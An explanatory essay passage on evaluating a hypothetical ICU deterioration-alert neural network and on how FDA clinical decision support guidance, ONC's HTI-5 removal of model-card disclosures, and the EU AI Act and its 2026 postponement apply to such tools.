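Even after a year, the hospital would not know whether the alert saves lives. Suppose 10% of the ICU's patients die and the alert could reduce that to 9%. A randomized trial would need about 27,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and this hospital would need more than 13 years to enroll them. The hospital can check the alert's accuracy on its own, but evidence about deaths has to come from trials that many hospitals run together.

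Accuracy becomes harder to judge once staff respond to the alerts. If 35 of 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without treatment and staff rescue 12 of them in time, only 23 deteriorate. That is below the 25% limit, so the hospital would switch off an alert that was helping patients. Counting every flagged patient who received new treatment as a correct prediction could instead make the alert look more accurate than it is, a risk in the test of Epic's second sepsis model. The hospital could hide one alert in ten at random and compare outcomes, but staff might well refuse to withhold warnings they believe in.

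### A scorecard as a rival

A hospital that followed Rich Caruana's rule that experts must be able to understand and edit a model would keep the network switched off regardless of the silent run's results. Someone who agrees with Cynthia Rudin would ask the hospital to build a scorecard from its past records and run it alongside the network. Abgrall and colleagues include a comparison with simpler models in their checklist for clinicians, and also ask whether a hospital can retrain the model on its own data.

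Suppose the card also flags 100 patients and finds 32 of the 50 who deteriorate. The network's lead of three patients could easily be chance. If that lead persisted for a year, the network would find 12 more of the roughly 200 patients who deteriorate. Whether that justifies using a black box depends on how much the staff can do for those 12.

The card is also probably easier to correct than the network. Clinicians who discover that the card gives too few points for deep coma can change the points and keep using it. If they found a fault in the network, they would probably have to switch off the alert until the company retrained the network, and then test it again.

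### What the three inputs are for

Lipton objects that "interpretable" has several meanings, so the hospital has to decide what the three inputs in the message on the nurse's phone are meant to help her do.

If explanations only suggest what a nurse should check first at the bedside, they need to name something she can check. Their faithfulness to the model matters less, because she will examine the patient anyway. Explanations meant to help a doctor dismiss false alerts have to be faithful. If the hospital uses explanations to find shortcuts in the model, an auditor needs faithful ones for many patients, and the nurse may not need to see any.

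Suppose the hospital wants the list to help staff dismiss false alerts, and tests it on old cases. Staff dismiss 60% of the false alerts and 15% of the true ones without the list, but 40% and 5% with it. In the silent run, 65 of the 100 alerts were false, so the list would lead staff to follow 13 more false alerts and three or four more true ones. The list fails its stated purpose because it mostly makes staff more likely to follow alerts, whether true or false.

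The hospital might still keep the alert. Following it means walking to a bedside, and 13 wasted visits may be acceptable in exchange for reaching three or four more patients in trouble. The same result would be much more worrying for a system that recommends drug doses.

### Finding out whether the alert follows the staff

If staff had already called a doctor or ordered urgent tests before 20 of the 35 correct alerts, only 15 of every 100 alerts would give early warning.

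Late alerts may occur because the network's predictions depend on what the staff do, or because the predictions and the staff's actions both follow from the same falling blood pressure. To distinguish between these explanations, the hospital needs to run altered records through the network. Suppose a patient has a predicted risk of 24%, and the record contains an extra lactate test with a normal result. Deleting a reassuring result should leave the risk unchanged or raise it. If the risk falls to 14%, the order itself had raised the prediction, and this alert would not have gone off without it.

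For this test, the company has to supply a copy of the model that the hospital can experiment on, but it does not have to reveal the weights. Companies have little reason to offer such access unless a contract or the law requires it.

### The FDA's fourth criterion

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them:

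1. The software does not analyze medical images, or signals or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a laboratory result.
3. It supports or offers recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing the professional's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

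The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, and how they built and tested it. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. A developer may use machine learning and keep the software proprietary, as long as the professional gets enough information to judge the recommendation. The guidance is not binding, but it shows how the agency intends to apply the law.

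This is mostly what Lipton calls informativeness. It also includes one part of decomposability, which is that the professional should be able to understand the inputs. It does not require simulatability, so a deep network could qualify.

A post hoc explanation could meet part of the criterion. One of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails the criterion because its maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the development and validation data, and does not show which variables most influenced the recommendation. An attribution method could fix only the last of these faults. The FDA adds that some developers may need to run usability tests, which can show that professionals understand an explanation but not that it is faithful to the model.

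The hypothetical alert would fail the criterion regardless of what it displayed, because the FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet it. The FDA argues that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation, and that urgency increases automation bias. Its examples of software that counts as a device include an alarm for sepsis and an alert that uses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to detect deterioration.

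That deterioration alert also fails the first criterion, because the FDA counts repeated measurements of a signal as a pattern. Many deep learning models for intensive care take such measurements as input, so better explanations would not exempt them. The Hypotension Prediction Index would fail for the same reason, since it predicts low blood pressure from the arterial pressure waveform. Abgrall and colleagues cite the index as an effective tool with no straightforward physiological explanation.

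Replacing the network with a scorecard would not exempt the alert either, because the decision would be just as urgent even if a nurse could check the arithmetic. The fourth criterion therefore supports critics of black boxes less than its wording suggests. Explaining the basis for less urgent advice can help exempt it from device regulation, but urgent alerts stay regulated whether or not anyone can read the model.

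The FDA can treat prediction software differently depending on how far ahead it predicts. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if the software uses accepted clinical evidence and helps with planning. Software that predicts death in the hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care, remains a device.

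The FDA revised this guidance on January 6, 2026. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the agency moved its treatment of urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth but kept the same overall approach. It still did not define "time-critical". A corrected version on January 29 removed leftover references to urgency from the discussion of the third criterion.

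The exclusion now depends more clearly on the claim that people cannot properly review a recommendation in a hurry. This is plausible, but the experiment in which ICU doctors judged unsafe doses in a simulated ward cannot confirm it, because the doctors were under no time pressure.

### Disclosure rules that end on December 28, 2026

Another set of federal rules covers predictive tools in record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification program for such software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including who built and funded it, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on,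 how well it performed in validation, and how the developer would monitor it.

The rule behind these "model cards" does not require transparency in any of Lipton's three senses. It does not require post hoc explanations either, and providing one would not satisfy it. A hospital could read all 31 facts without learning why an alert went off for a particular patient. The cards mainly help people who judge models by testing, because they show whether the developer tested the tool on patients like the hospital's own.

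The requirement is about to end because ONC removed it in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule known as HTI-5 that is meant to reduce the burden on software developers. According to GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, it was published on October 28, 2026, and its main effective date is December 28, so developers still have to provide the cards in early December. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule also ends developers' duties to manage the risks of predictive tools and keep the disclosed information up to date.

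ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the people who actually read the cards were the hospital staff who choose software and oversee its safety. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels in a letter to the agency.

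The objection about readers is a good one, since no nurse in the invented hospital would open a model card at 3 a.m. But the committee considering the alert would want one before it agreed to a silent run. ONC's appeal to the FDA is stronger for this alert, which the FDA's guidance treats as a device, than for slower tools that fall outside device regulation. Nonalgorithmic notes that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal safeguard left for those tools. That rule can help patients whom a model treats unfairly because of race, sex, age or disability, but it does not require developers to show that the model predicts well.

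Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and ask for them again whenever the developer updates the model. It also advises them to record how often staff override the software. Its example is a Medicare pilot in which AI systems screen requests for treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after human review. People know these figures only because the government kept records and later had to release them.

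The hypothetical hospital should ask for more than the facts about training and validation on the old cards, since those would not show whether the alert depends on what the staff already suspect. To test that, the hospital needs the company's permission to run altered records through the network.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are in this category because they are, or belong to, products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Others are in it because Annex III lists their use. If the invented hospital were in Europe, the deterioration alert would most likely count as a medical device and come under Annex I.

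Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Abgrall and colleagues note that the Act does not require explanation tools or set a level of explainability, but entitles users to relevant documentation. In Lipton's terms, the article calls for informativeness. The hospital must be able to tell what a predicted risk of 20% refers to, how reliable it is and for which patients it may be wrong.

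A post hoc explanation could help a system comply with Article 13, but it would not be enough by itself and would not always be necessary. A well-calibrated risk estimate with clear documentation might be enough. An unfaithful explanation could make compliance harder, because it would lead staff to misinterpret the output. It is still uncertain how strictly regulators will read Article 13.

Article 86 applies when an organization uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone. If that person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

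This right covers systems listed in Annex III, so it would not normally apply to a medical device under Annex I. But Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients. A model that helped decide which emergency patients got the last ICU bed might therefore qualify, while an alert for patients already in the ICU probably would not.

Where Article 86 does apply, the hospital must give reasons for its decision, which is close to what Maya Krishnan wanted people to ask for. Suppose a family asks why their father did not get the last bed. The hospital could answer that the model ranked him as lower risk and that a doctor agreed because the father's breathing had improved. A list of attribution scores would not be enough, because it describes only the prediction and not the doctor's reasoning. But if the doctor just followed the ranking, the factors behind it would be the main elements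 of the decision, and the hospital might need a faithful account of them.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also requires organizations to inform people about automated decision-making. Abgrall and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The law's specific protections cover decisions a computer makes alone, so they would rarely apply to an alert that sends a nurse to the bedside.

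### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

None of the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, explains that the duties were postponed because the technical standards and the bodies that assess products were not ready.

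A European hospital that bought the alert in December 2026 would therefore wait about 20 months before Article 13 applied to the company. Medical device law would apply in the meantime. The hospital would also already have a duty to support its staff's understanding of AI. This duty required a sufficient level of understanding until the Omnibus weakened it.

Article 86 is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed. But it depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system, so patients may not be able to use it before December 2027 either.

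The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", a category that can make AI in a product high-risk. AI that only assists users or improves efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The change is unlikely to help the company, because a missed deterioration could kill a patient.

LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that could matter more, which would move medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to products in Section B, and lawmakers have to write equivalent requirements into the rules for each type of product. The Omnibus has already made this change for machinery. If lawmakers did the same for medical devices, Article 13 would not bind the maker of an ICU alert in August 2028 unless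 lawmakers added a similar duty to medical device law.
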